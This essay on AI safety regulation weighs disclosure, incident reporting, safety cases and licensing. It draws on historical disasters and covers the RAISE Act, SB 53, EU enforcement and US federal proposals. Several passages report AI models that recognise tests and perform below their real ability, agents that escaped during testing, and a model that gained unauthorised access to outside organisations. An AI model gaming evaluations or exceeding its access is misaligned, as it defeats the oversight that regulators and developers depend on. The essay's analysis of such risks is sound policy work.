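Any binding rule costs firms some money and gives them a reason to lobby. The regulator also usually knows less than the firms about their newest products. How much damage these problems do depends largely on how the legislature writes and funds the law. It can base a firm's obligations on its size, pay for enough reviewers, give inspectors access to the firm's own tests and engineers, and avoid changing the requirements for half-built projects. Long waits for approval are a problem only under laws that require approval, and more staff can shorten them.

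A law that makes a few large AI developers disclose how they handle risk avoids several of these problems. Under the RAISE Act, companies do not need the state's permission to release a model, so New York is unlikely to cause anything like the drug lag. Unlike Japan's shutdown, which took away cheap electricity, the Act does not take useful models away from people. Some critics say it favours established companies, but its full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If those duties cost $3 million a year, they would cost a developer at most 0.6 cents per dollar of revenue.

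The Act is much more exposed to the problem the FAA had with Boeing, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the summary that the state receives. A summary can be honest and complete by the developer's own standards and still leave officials unaware that a particular ability is dangerous. New York's office is in a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of experience with aircraft and could refuse to certify one. Outside evaluators could help, but the Act requires a developer only to describe how it uses them.

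Regulatory capture is probably a smaller danger at first, because an office that cannot approve or ban a model has few favours to give. The danger will grow if the office uses its power to consider new reporting rules. The Act doesn't require developers to report many near misses, and American offshore drilling rules had the same gap before 2010. If New York's officials try to close it, developers can object to the cost, as the oil companies did, and the officials won't have the near-miss reports that could justify the cost.

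## Must a safety law wait for a disaster?

Lawmakers often accept the cost of a safety rule only after a disaster. Congress passed the coal mine safety law of 1969 after the Farmington explosion, and the drug law of 1962 after thalidomide. A legislature that waits learns more about what it needs to prevent, but its law comes too late for the first victims. Some disasters might also be too large to learn from.

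### Three disasters and the laws that followed

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, about 1,500 people died. Its lifeboats had room for only about half the people on board, yet it carried more boats than British law required. The rules dated from 1894 and treated every ship above 10,000 tons alike, and the Titanic was over 46,000 tons. A nearby ship missed the Titanic's distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. Within two years, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*, Britain required passenger ships to carry enough lifeboats for everyone and to keep a radio watch day and night.

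On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, mostly teenage girls. The owners had received many warnings and refused to install sprinklers, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Our History*. The state set up a commission, which held hearings in several cities and sent questionnaires to employers, engineers and fire officers (SNAC's *New York (State). Factory Investigating Commission*). Thirty-six new laws followed in four years, according to the newspaper The Chief. The 1913 laws covered fire drills, exits and the number of people allowed in a factory (Mission US, an educational project, 2020).

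After the Bhopal gas leak of December 1984, Americans worried about chemical plants near their homes. In August 1985, a leak at Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act the next year. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* traces the law to Bhopal. Before the law, people had no guaranteed right to know even the names of the toxic chemicals at a nearby plant, according to *EPA Must Strengthen Protections for Citizens* (2021), by the advocacy group Coming Clean.

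Disasters make such laws easier to pass partly because they get people's attention. Most voters have no reason to study factory exits until they read about a deadly fire. Disasters also provide evidence. The Triangle building's promoters had called it fireproof, but after the fire nobody could argue that its workers had been safe. Opponents of regulation then find it harder to win, but they keep objecting. In 1913 a spokesman for New York's retail bakers warned that a proposed law would put practically every cellar bakery in the city out of business within ten years, and probably within five (Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Fire*).

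Passing safety laws after disasters has worked fairly well when each disaster killed far fewer people than the resulting law protected, but it would work badly for a danger that could kill millions the first time.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

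The United States restricted CFCs before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) describes how consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half and how the government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in 1978. A 1977 law had allowed regulators to control any substance they could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger people, without proving that it already had. European governments thought the science too weak to justify the cost and preferred to wait.

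In September 1987, countries meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998, although the science was still unfinished. Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists considered this an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Six months after the agreement, a scientific review concluded that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss and that ozone had also thinned over Europe, North America and Asia.

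The discovery of the Antarctic ozone "hole" frightened people and helped bring about the treaty, so the treaty was not purely the result of foresight. But governments agreed to it before most of the expected harm had occurred, and large numbers of victims had not forced them to act.

The treaty probably succeeded mainly because its benefits appeared to far exceed its costs. American officials estimated that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, joining was worthwhile even if the theory had only a 1-in-170 chance of being right. Sunstein also gives a later estimate for the whole world, in which the benefits are only about five times the costs. At that ratio, the theory would have needed about a one-in-five chance of being right to justify the treaty, which is still far short of proof.

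It also helped that industry could do without CFCs. American producers had made progress on substitutes by 1986 and saw a chance to sell them abroad if other countries gave up CFCs too. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund that started at $400 million helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that rich countries far from the equator had selfish reasons to protect the ozone layer, which is less true of climate change.

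The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* disputes that the Montreal Protocol averted a crisis at minimal cost, and calls the treaty a cautionary tale. But *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Rockström, González and Zaelke, 2025) describes the ozone layer as the only planetary system that people have endangered and then started to restore.

Frontier AI has only some of these advantages. A few companies make most of it, as with CFCs, but nobody sells a safer substitute that does the same job. Governments also see leadership in AI, unlike leadership in CFCs, as a source of wealth and military power.

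### Reasons to wait

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but its harms are hard to predict. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Opponents of an early law can therefore argue that it rests on guesses, while supporters can argue that a later law would meet more resistance.

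Some widely used technologies are harder to regulate than others. CFCs had been on the market for about forty years when Molina and Rowland published their theory, yet industry replaced them quickly and for less money than it had predicted. A powerful open-weight model could be much harder to withdraw once people have downloaded it.

Waiting also gives researchers time to learn, and an early law may later look foolish. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Three years later, scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Repealing the ban in 1982 would have been a mistake, even though it would have followed the latest evidence.

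The value of waiting depends partly on whether a government can undo the rule. Suppose a study due next year will show whether a danger is real. If the rule would make firms spend $10 billion on equipment they cannot resell, it may be wise to wait for the study. If firms would only have to pay inspectors for a year, the government can pass the rule now and drop it later at little cost. Laws are often hard to repeal, though, so opponents have some reason to treat even an inexpensive one as permanent.

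An early law may also address the wrong danger. A legislature worried about AI in 2015 might well have written rules for self-driving cars and none for chatbots that can discuss virology. The RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes some of the most capable models.

Waiting for a disaster doesn't guarantee a well-designed law either. After the Titanic sank, Congress required more lifeboats on American ships. In July 1915 the owners of the Eastland, a Great Lakes steamer with a history of instability, added boats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later the ship rolled over beside a Chicago dock, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton blamed the capsizing on the extra weight.

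### Reasons to act early

Some harm is impossible to undo once it becomes visible. Benedick says that chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone. Above that level, the springtime ozone layer collapsed. Decades of measurements had therefore given no warning, and even an immediate end to emissions would not have removed the chlorine quickly, because many CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and some for more than a century.

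No company or insurer could pay for losses on that scale. Trout accepts that insurance also struggles with harms that are diffuse or slow to appear, and notes that governments have often had to step in to manage catastrophic risks.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that very unlikely outcomes can matter more than all the likely ones together. Suppose a $1 billion accident has a 1-in-10 chance of happening each year, and an accident ten times as large is always ten times less likely. A $1 trillion accident then has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in size adds another $100 million to the expected yearly loss, so the total keeps growing as long as larger accidents are possible. If an accident ten times as large were instead a hundred times less likely, the $1 trillion accident would add only $100,000, and officials could almost ignore it.

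Weitzman, writing about climate change, thought that when people have little data about a danger, they cannot rule out that the worst cases account for most of the expected harm. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's most dramatic result holds only under special assumptions. The same reasoning could also justify almost unlimited spending on AI, asteroids and engineered viruses all at once, which no society can afford. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to take extreme cases seriously, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much to spend.

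A more practical reason to start early is that regulators take time to build. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the new AI office hired its first full-time employee 15 months later. International rules can take longer. The First World War kept the 1914 ship safety treaty from coming into force, and countries did not agree on its successor until 1929 (IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements*). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that if AI starts speeding up its own development, governments will have much less time to adapt, and recommends writing emergency plans in advance. Even someone who doubts this will happen might accept the plans, because they take few resources to write.

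### A $2 billion rule and a $1 trillion loss

Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If *p* is the yearly chance without the rule, the rule pays for itself only if the harm it prevents on average, in billions of dollars, exceeds its cost:

$$\frac{p}{2} \times 1{,}000 > 2$$

This is true only if *p* is greater than 1 in 250.

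| Yearly chance of the disaster | Average harm prevented per year | Gain or loss after the rule's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $10 billion | $8 billion gain |
| 1 in 250 | $2 billion | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $1.5 billion loss |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $1.95 billion loss |

Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about the rule because one puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 50 and the other at 1 in 1,000. They will not be able to settle the argument soon by watching what happens, because a long run of years without a disaster is likely either way.

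For AI, people often turn to expert opinion instead. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The worry extends beyond a fringe, but saying that a catastrophe could happen doesn't establish how likely it is, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting wars or epidemics. Near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face are better evidence that some dangers are real, though nobody knows how to use one to estimate the yearly chance of disaster.

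The other numbers are uncertain too. If the rule cuts the risk by only a tenth instead of a half, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 50. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion and the rule still halves the risk, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 25,000. Almost any rule can pass the test if its supporters imagine a large enough disaster, so they should have to explain how the disaster would happen and why the rule would make it less likely.

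The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that the chance of catastrophe from very advanced AI cannot be meaningfully estimated, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. They are right that a figure such as 3.7% would be falsely precise, but a legislature still has to decide. If it rejects the $2 billion rule because of its cost, it is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 250, even if no one states that number.

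### The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. The same year, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

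In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that this standard would make some dangers easy to neglect. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Researchers also study what they can measure, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to ignore warnings.

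Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it can't show that AI is dangerous. Industries also ask for more evidence when an alarm is false, and those cases don't become famous.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how the developer works. A lack of evidence may justify postponing a ban on certain models, but it is a poor reason to postpone a rule that makes developers register their models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks, because those rules would produce the evidence. They list 15 such process measures, and the final RAISE Act contains versions of several.

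One objection is that governments will use the reports to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended testing models before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it forbids something.

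### Rules that gather evidence, tighten or expire

A law that only gathers information can be worth having even when a stricter one is not. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk of the $1 trillion disaster is 1 in 100, and a 90% chance that there is no risk at all. The average risk is 1 in 1,000, so the $2 billion rule would cost more than it would be expected to save. If officials could find out which is true, they would adopt the rule only if the danger were real, for a net gain of $3 billion a year. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $300 million a year. A reporting law that cost $50 million a year could therefore be worthwhile, even if it only partly reduced the uncertainty.

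The American law passed after Bhopal worked somewhat like this, by making factories report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox used those reports as data for their study of Responsible Care.

A law can also include a procedure for tightening its own rules. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years (UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). If they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member (*1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Benedick says the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to over 90. Under the 1974 version of the ship safety treaty, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object (IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS),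 1974*).

An AI law could set triggers in advance. For example, it could require a developer to meet a security standard before releasing any model that tests show can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive could still agree now on what should happen when it does. But someone has to run the tests honestly, and a model that detects a test may perform below its actual ability.

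Choosing the right trigger is also hard. Ozone rules that took effect only once ozone levels fell would have started too late. A limit on chlorine would have worked better, but nobody knew beforehand that two parts per billion was the dangerous level.

Lawmakers can instead give a law an expiry date, so that a mistaken rule doesn't last by default. The 1992 law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and Congress has renewed it every time. But an expiry date lets opponents end a law by blocking its renewal. The 1994 federal ban on selling many semi-automatic rifles ended in 2004 because Congress did not extend it.

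Five years without a disaster would provide almost no evidence about whether a law against rare disasters works. Lawmakers should therefore decide at the start which near misses and test results they will review when the law comes up for renewal.

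## What should a safety law demand?

A legislature can require firms to report near misses and test results. It can also go much further and require them to get permission before they sell a product. The table lists six forms of rule, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | What the firm must do | What the regulator must know | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about its hazards | Whether the facts are true | Understate them |
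| Incident reporting | Tell the state when something goes wrong | Which incidents are warnings of worse | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Management-based regulation | Write and follow its own safety plan | What a good plan looks like | Write a vague plan |
| Performance standard | Achieve a set result | How to measure the result | Do well only in the test |
| Safety case | Show with evidence that its operation is safe enough | Enough to find holes in the argument | Start from the conclusion |
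| Licensing | Get permission first | Whether the product is safe enough to allow | Withhold information, or move abroad |

### Making firms publish

The American law that followed Bhopal created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical a factory releases, but set no limit on those releases. James Hamilton later found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Over the next decade or so, reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by nearly half.

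Some of that fall was not real. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and those that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that factories had reported. Better checking can also make a disclosure law look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

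The evidence that bad publicity changes behaviour is stronger. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about workplaces whose fines passed a cutoff of roughly $40,000. In a 2020 paper, Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the inspection lottery study, compared the neighbours of workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. Johnson found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The agency would have needed about 210 extra inspections to reduce violations by as much as one press release did.

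Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their own workers would react. A worker can easily understand that a nearby factory had an unguarded saw, and can complain or leave. Customers would find it much harder to judge a summary of virology tests on an AI model, so disclosure by AI developers probably works mainly through journalists, investors and the developers' own staff.

### Near misses that pilots report themselves

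In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew, who died in the crash.

The FAA responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

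Nobody knows how many crashes voluntary reporting by pilots has prevented. An increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots are more willing to report. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. The government already had data on thousands of close calls before the 2025 collision near Washington.

An AI version could let engineers report an escaped agent to a neutral body without exposing themselves or their employer to a fine. That would weaken deterrence a little, but a regulator can't punish a firm for an incident it never hears about. The definition of an incident matters too. New York's Act generally requires that somebody be hurt, whereas an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers,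 which New York's law includes.

### When a firm should write its own plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing a result, and note that the law can intervene at any of these stages. A rule requiring sprinklers applies to the acting, a limit on coal dust applies to the result, and management-based regulation applies to the planning. American meat plants, for instance, have to work out where germs could get into their food, decide how to control them at each point, and keep records that inspectors can read.

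Their advice on choosing among these depends on how much the firms differ and how easily the government can measure results:

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms much alike | Prescribed equipment or a performance standard | Prescribed equipment |
| Firms very different | Performance standard | Management-based regulation |

A performance standard lets each firm find its own cheapest method, which is valuable when firms differ, but it requires a result that someone can measure. If nobody can measure the result, the regulator has to prescribe a method, unless the firms are too different for one method to suit them all. In that case, the regulator must let firms choose their own methods and check how they make the choice. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this requires regulators to get involved at several stages of production, and that nobody can say exactly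 what "good management" is.

The best measurement of such laws comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), which used data on about 31,000 American factories. Fourteen states had required factories to write plans for reducing their toxic chemicals, but most of these states did not require factories to carry out the plans. The laws still lowered toxic releases by nearly 30%, though the effect faded after about six years. This is a much better result than the chemical industry got from Responsible Care, which had no legal force.

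The size of the effect is uncertain because Bennear had to use the factories' own reports. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts during the 1990s could have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold.

The result may not apply to AI. Chemicals cost money, so a manager who has to look for ways to waste less may find some that pay for themselves. That would also explain why the effect faded, since the easy savings run out. An AI developer that has to write a plan is more likely to find precautions that cost money or delay a release, and it has less reason to adopt those voluntarily.

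On the whole, though, frontier AI belongs in the bottom right of the table, because developers use different methods and keep them secret, and nobody can measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster. A law could still prescribe the few precautions that suit every developer, such as running dangerous tests offline, and leave the rest to each company's plan.

### Why tests of AI danger cannot yet support a standard

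A performance standard is only as reliable as the test used to enforce it. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers had discovered the difference by fitting instruments to the cars and driving them.

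AI models can produce a similar error without anybody intending it, because some of them can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and does nothing dangerous in those. The testers will measure a rate of 0.1%. If the law allows 0.5%, the model will pass even though its rate in real use is twice the limit.

Even honest tests have trouble with rare failures. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

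$$(1-p)^n$$

For testers to be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, the model has to pass about 3 million tests without a failure. A computer can run that many. But if people made 10 million dangerous requests a year, a model that only just met this standard would still help with about ten of them.

Those people also choose their requests deliberately. A criminal can try hundreds of wordings until one works, and may find one that the testers never thought of. Testers can miss abilities too, because a model that fails a task with one set of tools may succeed with better ones. A safety standard therefore needs to account for the most a model can do, which may be more than its test score shows.

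A legislature would also have to decide what score is too high. Car emissions have a known chemical effect, but nobody can convert a model's score on a virology exam into a number of deaths per year. For now, performance standards suit narrower questions, such as whether hired hackers can steal a developer's model weights within a month.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform off Scotland, started a pump whose safety valve another crew had removed for maintenance. The paperwork about the valve had not reached the night shift. Gas leaked past a temporary cover and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping, which fed the fire, and 167 men died.

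Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspectors had visited the platform the month before and missed the faults in how it handled such paperwork. He thought detailed regulations encouraged companies to comply with the rules instead of thinking about their own hazards. Since 1992, the operator of a British offshore platform has had to write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough to operate. The regulator must accept the case before the platform can run. A safety case is stricter than a safety plan, because a firm can follow its plan perfectly and still be unable to show that the result is safe.

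Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since, but such disasters are so rare that this proves little. Serious oil and gas leaks are more common, and reported ones fell by roughly half between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, though the industry was also running its own campaign against leaks at the time. The death rate is lower in European waters than in American waters, which is also consistent with a benefit from safety cases, but Norway has a good record without requiring formal ones.

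A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In a 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. A careful sceptic could have spotted this by reading the document, so the method depends heavily on a regulator who is willing and able to look for flaws.

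An AI developer could argue that its model cannot cause a disaster, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not try. The first argument is the easiest to support, because testers can give a model every advantage and show that it still fails. But this argument will stop working as models improve. Developers will then have to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, where the evidence is weakest.

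A regulator that insisted on strong evidence might therefore have to reject every safety case for the most capable models. Supporters would say that is the rule's purpose, while opponents would call it a ban. A legislature can avoid some of this dispute by stating in advance how much risk it will accept, but then it has to choose a figure, which New York's first bill did not specify.

### Europe's rules and its small enforcement office

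New York's RAISE Act is mostly management-based, with some disclosure and incident reporting requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, under which governments require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach but demands more. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. According to the Commission, most of these developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this. Under the code, developers still set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The theft of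 a model's weights counts as a serious incident even if nobody gets hurt, unlike in New York.

The duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing models itself and ordering companies to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York.

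The EU AI Office is small for its job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office still moved quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. It also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

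Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a company is using for research or development before putting them on the market, which could exempt an agent that escapes during an early test. That would be a serious gap, because several of the worst incidents have happened during testing.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter that complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and says the EU needs the capacity to verify them. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc,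 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### An American licence without a licensing law

Licensing is the strongest form of regulation, and its use for drugs and aircraft in the United States has shown both what it can prevent and how it can fail. A firm cannot start until the regulator approves, so the regulator doesn't have to catch wrongdoing. But the regulator must understand the product well enough to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement before release would be effective only if the federal testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.

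The United States has no law that licenses AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework instead. Officials use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence.

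Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing but together they do, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request.

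That seems to describe the pressure on developers accurately. The think tank, which opposes the administration on most issues, also accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The delays were also short, at less than three weeks for Anthropic and 12 days for OpenAI, whereas the drug lag could last years.

The larger problem is secrecy. Under an ordinary licensing law, the criteria are public and a firm can challenge a refusal in court. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by November. Developers outside the process cannot know what standard they must meet, and nobody else can check whether officials treat rival companies alike. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) also objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The tests required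 by the order also cover only hacking, so they might miss a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

### Three bills before Congress

Three proposals from members of Congress would give such powers a legal basis, but none had passed by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

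| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main demand | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or public use |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

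The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened at Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues see delay as its main weakness. The government's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

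In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, but its regulator would have to write standards for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. Evaluators inside a company could at least see how a model behaves in daily use, where it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested.

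Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer private verifiers because they doubt that fixed rules can keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. But a private verifier has to measure the same things and may want to keep its customers happy. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, faster and more independently.

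An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays the tester. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their readings. In a 2013 paper, they found that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories with these auditors also cut their pollution.

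On 3 December, American AI developers agreed with the White House's AI task force to appoint external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. A law could fix this cheaply by having the government assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all the developers.

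## What have the first AI safety laws done so far?

New York's RAISE Act has not taken effect yet, but California's SB 53, which has nearly the same text, has applied since January 2026. Its first year is the best available evidence of how the RAISE Act may work. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

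### A smaller law after a veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers' risk assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version that passed in August 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, they would also have had to secure it against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who rarely intervene in state bills.

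After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) explains that Wiener's next bill followed the group's recommendations. The committee called the bill "light-touch" because it set no specific standards for a company's safety plan. The bill passed the Senate with no votes against it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

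California requires nearly the same things of large developers as New York does, but gives them 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents.

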